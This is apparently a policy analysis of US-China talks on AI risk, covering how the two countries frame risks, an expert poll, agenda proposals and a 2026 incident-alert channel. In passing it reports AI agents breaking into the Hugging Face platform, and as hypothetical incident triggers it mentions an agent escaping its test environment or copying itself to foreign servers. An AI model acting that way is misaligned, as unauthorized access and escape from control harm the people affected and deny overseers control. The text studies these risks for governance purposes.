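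The researchers read the documents line by line in the original languages and picked out 430 passages. They labeled each passage by the risk or governance method it discussed, using an adapted version of a scheme from Georgetown University. Two of them then graded each case of overlap independently and discussed their disagreements until they agreed. They rated overlap "strong" if most or all of the material showed the same understanding, "moderate" if there were also key differences, and "weak" if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or emphases.

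| Overlap | Risks | Methods of governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias; systems that nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing and registration; watermarks; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
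| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on data and computing power; liability; pilot projects |

The weak overlap on risk assessments could make rankings hard to exchange, because it concerns how the two countries identify and measure paths to harm. The areas graded "moderate" also include some large differences. Documents from both countries mention AI-aided chemical and biological weapons. The American ones consider how much AI adds to what somebody could already find on the internet. CAICT, a Chinese state-linked think tank, tests models for hazardous chemicals under the heading of "content security", in a subcategory with gambling and pornography. Both countries worry about cyberattacks, but an American executive order also addresses the risk of helping "countries of concern", a category that includes China, to improve their own cyber capabilities.

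American companies discuss persuasion by AI as a dangerous capability, while the Chinese documents barely recognize it as one. But Chinese regulators have long paid attention to algorithms that can sway public opinion or mobilize people, so Siddiqui and colleagues think mass persuasion is or could become a concern of the Chinese state too. If so, defining the risk better might do more than new evidence to bring the two sides together.

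The study measures how similarly the two countries describe a risk, not how much they worry about it. Both countries could define reliability in the same words and consider it a minor problem. The researchers acknowledge that common ground doesn't show where dialogue would be most valuable. They also didn't formally measure how consistently they had labeled the passages. Much of the American material came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since rescinded.

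Their advice on where to discuss each topic has probably held up better than the grades. They recommend that governments use official talks to agree on tests for capabilities that affect national security and to keep advanced AI from non-state actors. Standards bodies would discuss the reliability and robustness of commercial products, industry groups would handle watermarks, and Track 2 groups would explore newer ideas, such as using AI to test AI. Diplomats would therefore get one of the harder subjects, on which the two countries only partly agree, whereas they largely agree on reliability.

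### Kimmel's poll on value and feasibility

Kimmel polled experts on 12 topics, some taken from this study and others from news coverage of the AI dialogue that Trump and Xi announced in May 2026. The newsletter ChinaTalk published the results in September 2026. The respondents were seven former American officials who had taken part in official talks with China under Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden, and six people from Track 2 dialogues or AI safety. They gave each topic two scores from 1 to 5, one for feasibility (the chance that government talks could lead to meaningful progress) and one for value (the topic's importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI).

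Four topics led when Kimmel considered both scores together:

- the risk that AI models help people to make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks specific to non-state actors
- nuclear risk, on which the two governments had talked before

Kimmel explains that the first three ranked close together because the governments can discuss them technically and have broadly the same interests in them. The three also overlap. A terrorist who uses a model to design a pathogen fits all of them, so the poll may have counted the same worry three times.

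Both groups thought cooperation was valuable, though the Track 2 and AI safety group considered the topics more urgent. The groups differed more on feasibility. The former officials gave only two topics a better than 50% chance of productive talks: nuclear risk and the use of new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The other group was more optimistic about nearly every topic.

Three of the four top topics therefore scored below 50% among the people who had negotiated with China. They rank in the top four because they scored high on value, because the other group was optimistic about them, or both. Fixing software flaws scored above 50% among the former officials but is not in the top four.

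The former officials had reason to be cautious. China suspended several dialogues after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, and when the US defense secretary tried to call his counterpart about a Chinese spy balloon in 2023, the Chinese military didn't connect the call. Neither failure had anything to do with whether the topic was worth discussing. People in Track 2 dialogues mostly meet counterparts who want to talk, which may make them too hopeful. The former officials can probably judge better whether official talks will survive a crisis, while the Track 2 group can probably judge better whether the experts would have anything useful to discuss.

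Thirteen people are too few to establish a firm order of topics. If one of the seven former officials changed a score from 1 to 5, the group's average for that topic would rise by 0.57 points, and in the group of six the same change would add 0.67. Kimmel found the participants through professional connections, with some referrals for the second group, so they may come from the same circle and hold similar opinions. The gap in optimism between the groups is more credible than the order of the topics because it appeared on nearly all of them, although two very hopeful people in a group of six could produce much of it. The former officials were all American, so their scores partly reflect guesses about what Beijing would accept. Polling seven former Chinese officials on the same questions would be more useful than polling another 50 Americans.

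### Proposals for a short shared list

Several people have proposed a short list without holding a poll.

| Proposal | What to discuss | In what form |
|---|---|---|
| MacCarthy and Schonander | Offensive cyber capabilities; biological, chemical and nuclear weapons; errors that could cripple critical infrastructure | A regular exchange of methods, with no bargaining |
| Xiao | Misuse by non-state actors; malfunctions of advanced systems; effects on society | Different measures for each group, plus emergency contact points |
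| Liu Chong | When autonomy becomes dangerous; what counts as a security incident; when to slow or stop training | A shared vocabulary, with responses that change as the risk changes |

MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, chose risks that specialists can treat as technical problems. They would exclude export controls, Chinese access to American models and any pressure on China to restrict its open-source models, though they see value in joint work on making open models more secure. They want the talks to be "parallel", a term they borrow from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Each side would share its methods and act on what it learned for its own reasons, without waiting for a concession. The American and Chinese governments have since made plans to exchange practices for testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for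 Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

Others want more from the talks. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, has called for agreements that would probably place some limits on China's AI development and modest limits on American capabilities. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks the governments could define red lines for AI-aided cyber operations, biosecurity and military escalation. MacCarthy and Schonander think both ideas are too ambitious until the two sides have rebuilt some trust.

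Xiao takes her three groups from the International AI Safety Report. She puts misuse by non-state actors first because it offers "the clearest opportunity for early cooperation", beginning with cyberattacks and biology. The governments could, for example, identify kinds of critical infrastructure to protect and draw up voluntary lists of unacceptable cyber activities. But she also says effects on society, such as harm to children and lost jobs, may be the least politically sensitive group and so the easiest place to show goodwill. Her order therefore doesn't rank the groups by danger or strictly by how easy cooperation would be.

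Her colleague Sun Chenghao comes closer to proposing a joint ranking. In his chapter of the CISS report by Xiao and colleagues, he suggests that the two countries promote ways of classifying and assessing cross-border AI risks that more countries could accept. On military AI, which none of the lists in the table includes as a separate topic, he advises the two countries to build first on the principle that humans must control nuclear weapons, and to attempt technical cooperation later.

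Liu Chong works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, which has links to China's Ministry of State Security. In September 2026 he proposed that governments adjust their level of response as the risk changes, arguing that AI changes too fast for them to fix clear red lines. Under his proposal, governments would need common answers to the three questions in the table, but they would not have to share core technology or model parameters, or adopt the same industrial policy. The proposal appears in *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, a Korean news report that credits the South China Morning Post.

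A hypothetical version of such a scale would require a call to the other government within a day if an AI agent leaves its test environment, and a pause in training if one copies itself to servers abroad. Even the first level needs a lot of preparation. Triolo points out in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need domestic systems that require large AI companies to report serious incidents, and then a shared threshold for telling each other.

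Liu's scale would adapt to new dangers better than a fixed list, but someone has to decide when the risk has changed, and each government would presumably judge its own companies' models. A flexible system could also suit a government that wanted to avoid binding limits. Liu also suggests that American companies should lead in publishing information about risks, because many of their best models are closed. That would require more of the United States than of China.

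Biological misuse appears in the lists by Xiao and by MacCarthy and Schonander, and features prominently in Kimmel's poll. That makes it the natural first topic for talks, whichever hazard each government privately considers worst.

### Objections to ranking as a diplomatic tool

Governments may misstate what they fear, just as they may favor definitions of risk that suit them. A government that leads in cyber weapons might score cyberattacks low to keep them off the agenda, and one that has fallen behind might score them high. The minimum rule guards only against inflated scores. If Northland raised its score for fraud from 3 to 5, the average would go up but the minimum would stay at 3. Northland could still remove any topic by giving it a 1.

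One reply is that a false ranking is harder to defend when a government has to give reasons for it. The other side can compare those reasons with the government's laws, its tests and the documents it writes for its own public, as Siddiqui and colleagues did. If a government scores a hazard at 1 but spends heavily on defending against it, the other delegation can ask why, though the comparison won't prove that anyone lied.

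Another objection is that a shared list may shrink to topics on which neither side has to give anything up. A rule that favors topics neither side minds discussing makes this more likely, as does any preference for feasible topics. Kimmel answers that talks can begin with easy exchanges of information and then "ratchet up" to real technical and political cooperation. That is persuasive only if somebody creates a way to move the talks from one to the other. The governments could, for instance, reserve one place on every agenda for a topic with high value and low feasibility.

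The objection applies especially to MacCarthy and Schonander's plan, in which nobody gives anything up. They could reply that some good measures need no concession. When Biden and Xi both affirmed in 2024 that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, each government thought the restraint sensible for its own reasons, and they negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. But talks of this kind reduce risk only if they lead officials to do something at home that they would not otherwise have done.

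A ranking that governments agree on may also hide disagreement. Kimmel points out that an agreement means little if the two countries define its terms differently. In 2015 China and the United States agreed not to conduct or support cyber theft of trade secrets "with the intent" of helping their companies, but neither trusted the other to judge intent. A joint ranking can hide even more disagreement, because its order may depend on the sequence of votes.

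Besides publishing the two rankings separately, the governments can test whether they use the shared terms in the same way. Officials from each government could separately read ten short descriptions of AI failures and mark those that count as loss of control. If they agree on nine, they probably mean the same thing by the term. Marking the cases at random would produce agreement on about five, so if the officials agree on only that many, a joint statement that loss of control is their top priority would mean very little.

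Finally, governments may use talks to delay action. Kimmel describes a vocal camp in American policy circles that sees little incentive for China to give anything up and expects long negotiations to preserve the status quo. Kimmel adds that both governments may have reasons to talk and do nothing, such as filling out a summit statement or holding off binding rules. Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations writes in *中美AI博弈｜從斷鏈走向智能向善 為何需建立安全紅線？* that sitting down to talk is a major positive signal whatever the topic, which is what such critics fear. Xiao wants governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. If the two sides met every month, this could become a permanent freeze on such measures.

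Kimmel proposes leaving disputes such as export controls in the economic channels that already handle them, so that neither side has to suspend a measure to keep the safety talks going. It also helps if the governments act in parallel, without waiting for each other's consent, because the talks then don't delay either of them. They could also begin each meeting by reporting what they have changed at home since the last one, and drop a topic after two meetings with nothing to report. McGuire, whom VOA also quotes, thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. If he is right, the talks are not delaying a stronger agreement, and the main concern is to keep them from delaying what each country could do alone.

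## What has come of sharing risk assessments between governments

Since 2023 governments have compared their views of AI risk in international reports, in a network of testing institutes, at the United Nations and in talks between China and the United States. These efforts have so far led to some shared testing, a few broad principles, and an agreement between China and the United States to alert each other to serious AI incidents, but no joint ranking. There is no public definition of "serious" in the agreement between China and the United States.

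### International reports that leave the order open

The International AI Safety Report is the most thorough of the shared assessments. Governments commissioned it in November 2023 at the Bletchley Park summit in England. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads the roughly 100 experts who write it. About 30 countries, including China and the United States, nominated advisers for the first full edition, published in January 2025. The advisers comment on drafts, but the writers decide what goes in.

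The International AI Safety Report divides AI risks into three groups. Malicious use includes cyberattacks, AI-aided weapons, scams and manipulation. Malfunctions include unreliable systems and loss of control. Systemic risks, such as damage to the labor market, come from the widespread use of AI. The report summarizes the evidence on each risk, but it doesn't rank the risks or the groups, and it recommends no policies. Governments with different priorities can therefore support it, but a minister can't learn from it which risk to tackle first.

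Readers also cannot infer a ranking from which risks each edition covers. The 2025 edition covered six systemic risks, including privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The 2026 edition has sections on only two, the labor market and human autonomy. Its scope had narrowed to risks from the most capable systems, so the lack of a privacy section does not mean that privacy had become less important.

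Government institutes that test AI models have tried to agree on a method for assessing risks. Nine countries and the European Union launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024, without China. The network's *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024) lists six qualities of a good assessment. It should inform decisions, disclose its methods and results, cover a broad range of harms, involve people from many fields, happen at regular intervals, and allow outsiders to reproduce it.

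The institutes came closest to ranking risks when they wrote that members can prioritize areas of risk by severity, likelihood or society's resilience. They gave these criteria no weights, and each member can still assess risks in its own way. Resilience can also overlap with severity. A country with weak hospitals might expect more deaths from an engineered pathogen and so rate its severity higher. If it then moves pathogens up again for low resilience, it counts the weak hospitals twice.

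The network's later work has been mostly about measurement. Members have tested the same models together, and in 2025 they tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information and for hacking skills, among other things. Joint testing can reveal more than an exchange of rankings, because when two teams get different results from the same model, they know the difference lies in their methods. In December 2025 the members replaced "safety" in the network's name with "measurement" and "evaluation".

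The United Nations has the widest membership and the broadest scope. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and summarize the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts each year. It also created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others can discuss the panel's work, and scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026. Neither body has the job of ranking risks, and their remit excludes military AI, which the experts in Ebner and colleagues' study ranked as the most severe danger. The United States voted against the panel's appointments in February 2026. VOA reports that President Trump has since said his government opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

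### How climate scientists grade risks

An international body can rate risks without publishing a ranking, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does. Since 2001 its scientists have used five "reasons for concern": threatened ecosystems and cultures, extreme weather, the uneven distribution of harm, total damage worldwide, and large abrupt changes such as the collapse of an ice sheet. For each one they judge how much warming would raise the risk from undetectable to moderate, high and very high, and say how confident they are.

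The IPCC's 2023 synthesis report estimates that the risk of large abrupt changes becomes high at between 1.5°C and 2.5°C of warming (medium confidence) and very high at between 2.5°C and 4°C (low confidence). The report does not rank its five reasons for concern, but a finance minister can rank them by comparing the temperatures at which the risk for each becomes high.

AI has no equivalent of temperature in climate assessments. Scores on capability tests are the obvious candidate, but the same capability is more dangerous in a model anybody can download than in one a company monitors. Grading risks with a stated level of confidence would still help. If scientists rated cyberattacks "high, with medium confidence" and loss of control "moderate, with low confidence", governments could see that the scientists were less sure about loss of control, and would not mistake a poorly understood risk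 for a small one.

Grades are harder to agree on than descriptions, even in climate science, where the evidence is much better. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, and the 2007 report left out an updated diagram of the five "reasons for concern" after some governments objected. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) describes a harder problem for AI, because the technology changes quickly and scientists disagree about its dangers. The paper recommends pairing a UN process, which has political legitimacy, with deeper work by independent scientists. The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report now roughly fill those two roles, though neither produces grades like the IPCC's.

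### China and the United States, from Geneva to Washington

The first official talks on AI between the United States and China, held in Geneva in May 2024, suffered because the delegations were mismatched. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the United States sent technical experts, led by White House and State Department officials, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. The talks were supposed to cover military uses of AI but drifted into politics and trade. An exchange of risk rankings would probably have failed there too, because the American experts would have wanted to discuss the evidence for each entry, while the Chinese officials would have treated the list as a negotiating position.

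Presidents Biden and Xi made their statement on human control of nuclear weapons in November 2024. They had not ranked this danger against others. Both governments included the point in their written accounts of the meeting, but the statement was not a formal agreement and included no way to check what either military did.

Official talks on AI restarted only in 2026. MacCarthy and Schonander call Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos in April the turning point. At their summit in Beijing in May, Trump and Xi agreed that their governments would talk about AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a "protocol" of best practices to keep the most capable models away from non-state actors. China's foreign ministry confirmed the dialogue a few days later, and the South China Morning Post (2026) describes its purpose more broadly, as improving AI governance. One contributor to DigiChina's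 *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* says the summit's profound but less eye-catching achievements include starting to build institutions to address shared vulnerabilities.

Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that the first session took place in September, during a round of trade talks in the United States. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led it, according to National Business Daily (2026), a Chinese newspaper. The delegation heads now matched, but both were economic officials. MacCarthy and Schonander had asked for senior officials and technical experts on each side, but the Chinese ministry's announcement mentioned no experts. Neither government published a risk assessment from the session.

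Days later, at the White House, Xi told Trump that the two countries should keep exchanging views on AI's risks and benefits and work together to prevent its misuse, according to *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The governments then announced a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) closely matches the White House fact sheet described in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), but only the fact sheet uses the term "super intelligence".

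In a speech on November 10, Bessent outlined a fuller agenda for the next round. He expected the governments to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned that the two countries' interests would not always coincide.

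Between May and November, American officials emphasized first non-state actors, then incidents, then testing and human control. They may have been working through a list or responding to events. Neither government has published an order of priorities that would show which.

### What counts as an incident

The incident channel is the most concrete result of these talks, but it can't do much until the two governments agree on when to use it. Berkowitz noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each government would tell the other. Paul Triolo told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings, who also spoke to VOA, expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

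The tests give different answers in some cases.

| Event | Unauthorized access | Serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into the AI platform Hugging Face (July 2026) | Yes | Probably not |
| An agent accidentally shuts down a hospital's computers | Yes | Yes |
| A faulty AI trading program crashes a stock market (invented) | No | Yes |

A test based on harm alone would also overlook near misses. If an agent reached the controls of a power grid and engineers stopped it in time, nobody would be hurt, but the other country would have good reason to want to know. A test based on access alone could produce too many reports. If AI companies in the two countries recorded 10,000 unauthorized actions by agents a year, most of them trivial, officials would exchange about 27 messages a day, and an urgent one could easily go unread.

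Officials also need a severity threshold to know what silence means. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American hospital network fails and investigators trace the cause to a server in China. Before hearing from Beijing, officials in Washington think there is a 30% chance that it was an accident with an AI agent and a 70% chance that it was a deliberate attack. Assume for now that an attacker would never use the channel.

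If the governments have agreed that such accidents must be reported, China might report 90% of them within a day. When no call comes, the chance that it was an accident falls to

0.3 × 0.1 / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7) ≈ 4%

Without an agreed threshold, China might report only 20% of such accidents, because its officials might reasonably think that this one didn't qualify. The chance of an accident after a day of silence is then

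0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7) ≈ 26%

Silence would tell Washington very little in that case, since 26% is close to the 30% it started with.

The agreed threshold makes the channel more informative, but also more dangerous if it works badly. If a Chinese company hid its accident from its own government, Beijing couldn't report it, and officials in Washington would be 96% sure of an attack that never happened. Triolo's point that each country first needs a domestic system for reporting incidents is therefore very important. The governments should also agree that a missing call is never proof of an attack.

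An attacker might also claim that the attack was an accident. If attackers did this 30% of the time, a call from Beijing reporting an accident would raise the probability that it was one to only about 56%, even if real accidents were reliably reported. Officials would need some way to check the explanation afterwards.

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a permanent body that could handle most of these problems. It would develop shared definitions and taxonomies, exchange information routinely, set up procedures for each side to notify the other, and review incidents jointly. The definitions would help officials decide whether to call, and the reviews would help them find out whether the other side had told the truth.

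The institutes' joint statement suggests writing example scenarios to show when a risk exceeds what a government will tolerate. Chinese and American officials could use similar short cases to define "loss of control" and to classify incidents, marking each incident as "no call", "call between technical staff" or "call between leaders". Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders, so that case would be easy to mark. The governments could agree on how to mark the harder cases before an emergency.

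Godek and Elmgren base much of their design on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have discussed safety at sea since 1998. They argue that such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them. But China broke off these meetings, along with other talks, over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024. An AI incident channel would be most useful in a crisis of that kind, so the governments would need to promise to keep it open even when they suspend other talks.

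### What happened in November

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This sounds much broader than the 2024 nuclear statement, but VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement.

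Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), the Chinese account of the meeting, is more general. In it, Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to prevent AI security risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control. Trump calls for cooperation on farm products, energy and superintelligence. Neither mentions military decisions.

Set side by side, the two governments' accounts of their three meetings in 2026 show how much firmer the September agreement is.

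| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Best practices to keep models from non-state actors | A dialogue between governments on AI |
| Washington, September | A dialogue on risks and benefits; an incident channel | A dialogue on risks and benefits; an incident channel |
| Shenzhen, November | Humans involved in any military decision that uses AI | AI always under human control |

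The Chinese wording doesn't contradict Bessent. Xi may have said more in private than Xinhua reported, or Bessent may have turned a general remark into a specific commitment. Without a common text, outsiders can't tell which happened, and an American officer who thought China had broken the agreement would have no agreed wording to cite.

Bessent's wording also leaves unclear which military decisions require a human. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". A missile defense system that fires on its own at an incoming missile would break the first rule, but perhaps not the second. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the agreement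 would work or how anyone would monitor it.

The word "involved" is also weak, because an officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of targets is involved in the decision but hardly controls it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make. Liao also thinks there are too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war.

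By Trump's own account, he and Xi settled little. He told NBC that in China they had agreed it was good to have guardrails, at least minimal ones. When asked what "minimal" meant, he said they hadn't gone into definitions, according to HuffPost Greece.

The next round of the AI dialogue was separate from the leaders' meeting. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), a Taiwanese report, gives its date as November 27 and says officials were preparing it within the trade talks. Abiri (2026), in an article for Caixin on November 24, also described the round as still to come that month. Neither government seems to have published an account of a meeting on the 27th in the days that followed.

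The silence doesn't prove that the meeting didn't happen, since the governments may have chosen to keep a technical session quiet. But when officials held their first farm talks under the new US-China Board of Trade on November 23 and 24, China's commerce ministry announced them the next day, according to News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). Trump and Xi had agreed to create that board at the same May summit that produced the AI dialogue.

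Relations were also getting worse that week. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that the United States announced plans for new tariffs on November 25, including 20% on China, and that China's commerce ministry asked the United States a day later to return to dialogue. The United States had also tightened limits on Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centers. On December 1 the ministry accused the United States of trying to suppress China's AI industry through these limits and sanctions on AI start-ups, according to United Daily News.

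Holding the AI talks inside the trade talks makes this tension harder to avoid. The arrangement has advantages because trade officials meet often, Bessent and He are close to their leaders, and both countries want the trade talks to continue. But a dispute over tariffs or chips can now delay a conversation about pathogens, and the same officials have to handle both. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, which gives officials another deadline for the dialogue.

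### Whether shared assessments made a difference

The order of events suggests that a new model and a series of accidents did more than shared assessments to bring China and the United States back to official talks. The first full International AI Safety Report appeared in January 2025, but the two governments didn't agree to restart talks until May 2026, about a month after Anthropic announced Mythos. The incident channel followed in September, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and its purpose closely fits that event.

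Timing alone doesn't prove that these events caused the agreements. The May summit also dealt with chips, minerals and trade, and both leaders wanted to show that relations were improving. A dialogue on AI was easy to add because it required neither country to limit anything. Biden and Xi had agreed to the Geneva talks without a comparable shock, so leaders' interest can be enough to start talks, though the 2024 talks produced little.

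The assessments arguably gave people the concepts to interpret the shocks. Scientists had described AI-aided cyberattacks as a risk before Mythos appeared, and Chinese analysts cited the International AI Safety Report and Mythos together when they argued for talks. This influence is plausible but hard to trace in official texts, because phrases like "risks and benefits" and "human control" are so common that officials could have taken them from almost anywhere. Neither government has adopted the report's three groups as its agenda.

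Even in the network of institutes, where members share both methods and tests, it is hard to say whether the shared methods or the joint tests came first. The members announced their first joint test at the November 2024 meeting where they issued the statement on risk assessment, so the statement can't have prompted the test. More likely, both came from an earlier decision to cooperate.

Better evidence would be a government that changed something after seeing another's assessment, for instance by testing for a hazard it had ignored or lowering the level at which companies must report an accident. The talks between China and the United States have produced nothing like that. In the interview in which he announced the understanding on military decisions, Bessent still called the American laboratories' lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, United Daily News reports. Abiri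 argues that the talks should next cover what developers must do before they release a powerful system, since an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, so a better risk assessment might not be enough to change his mind.
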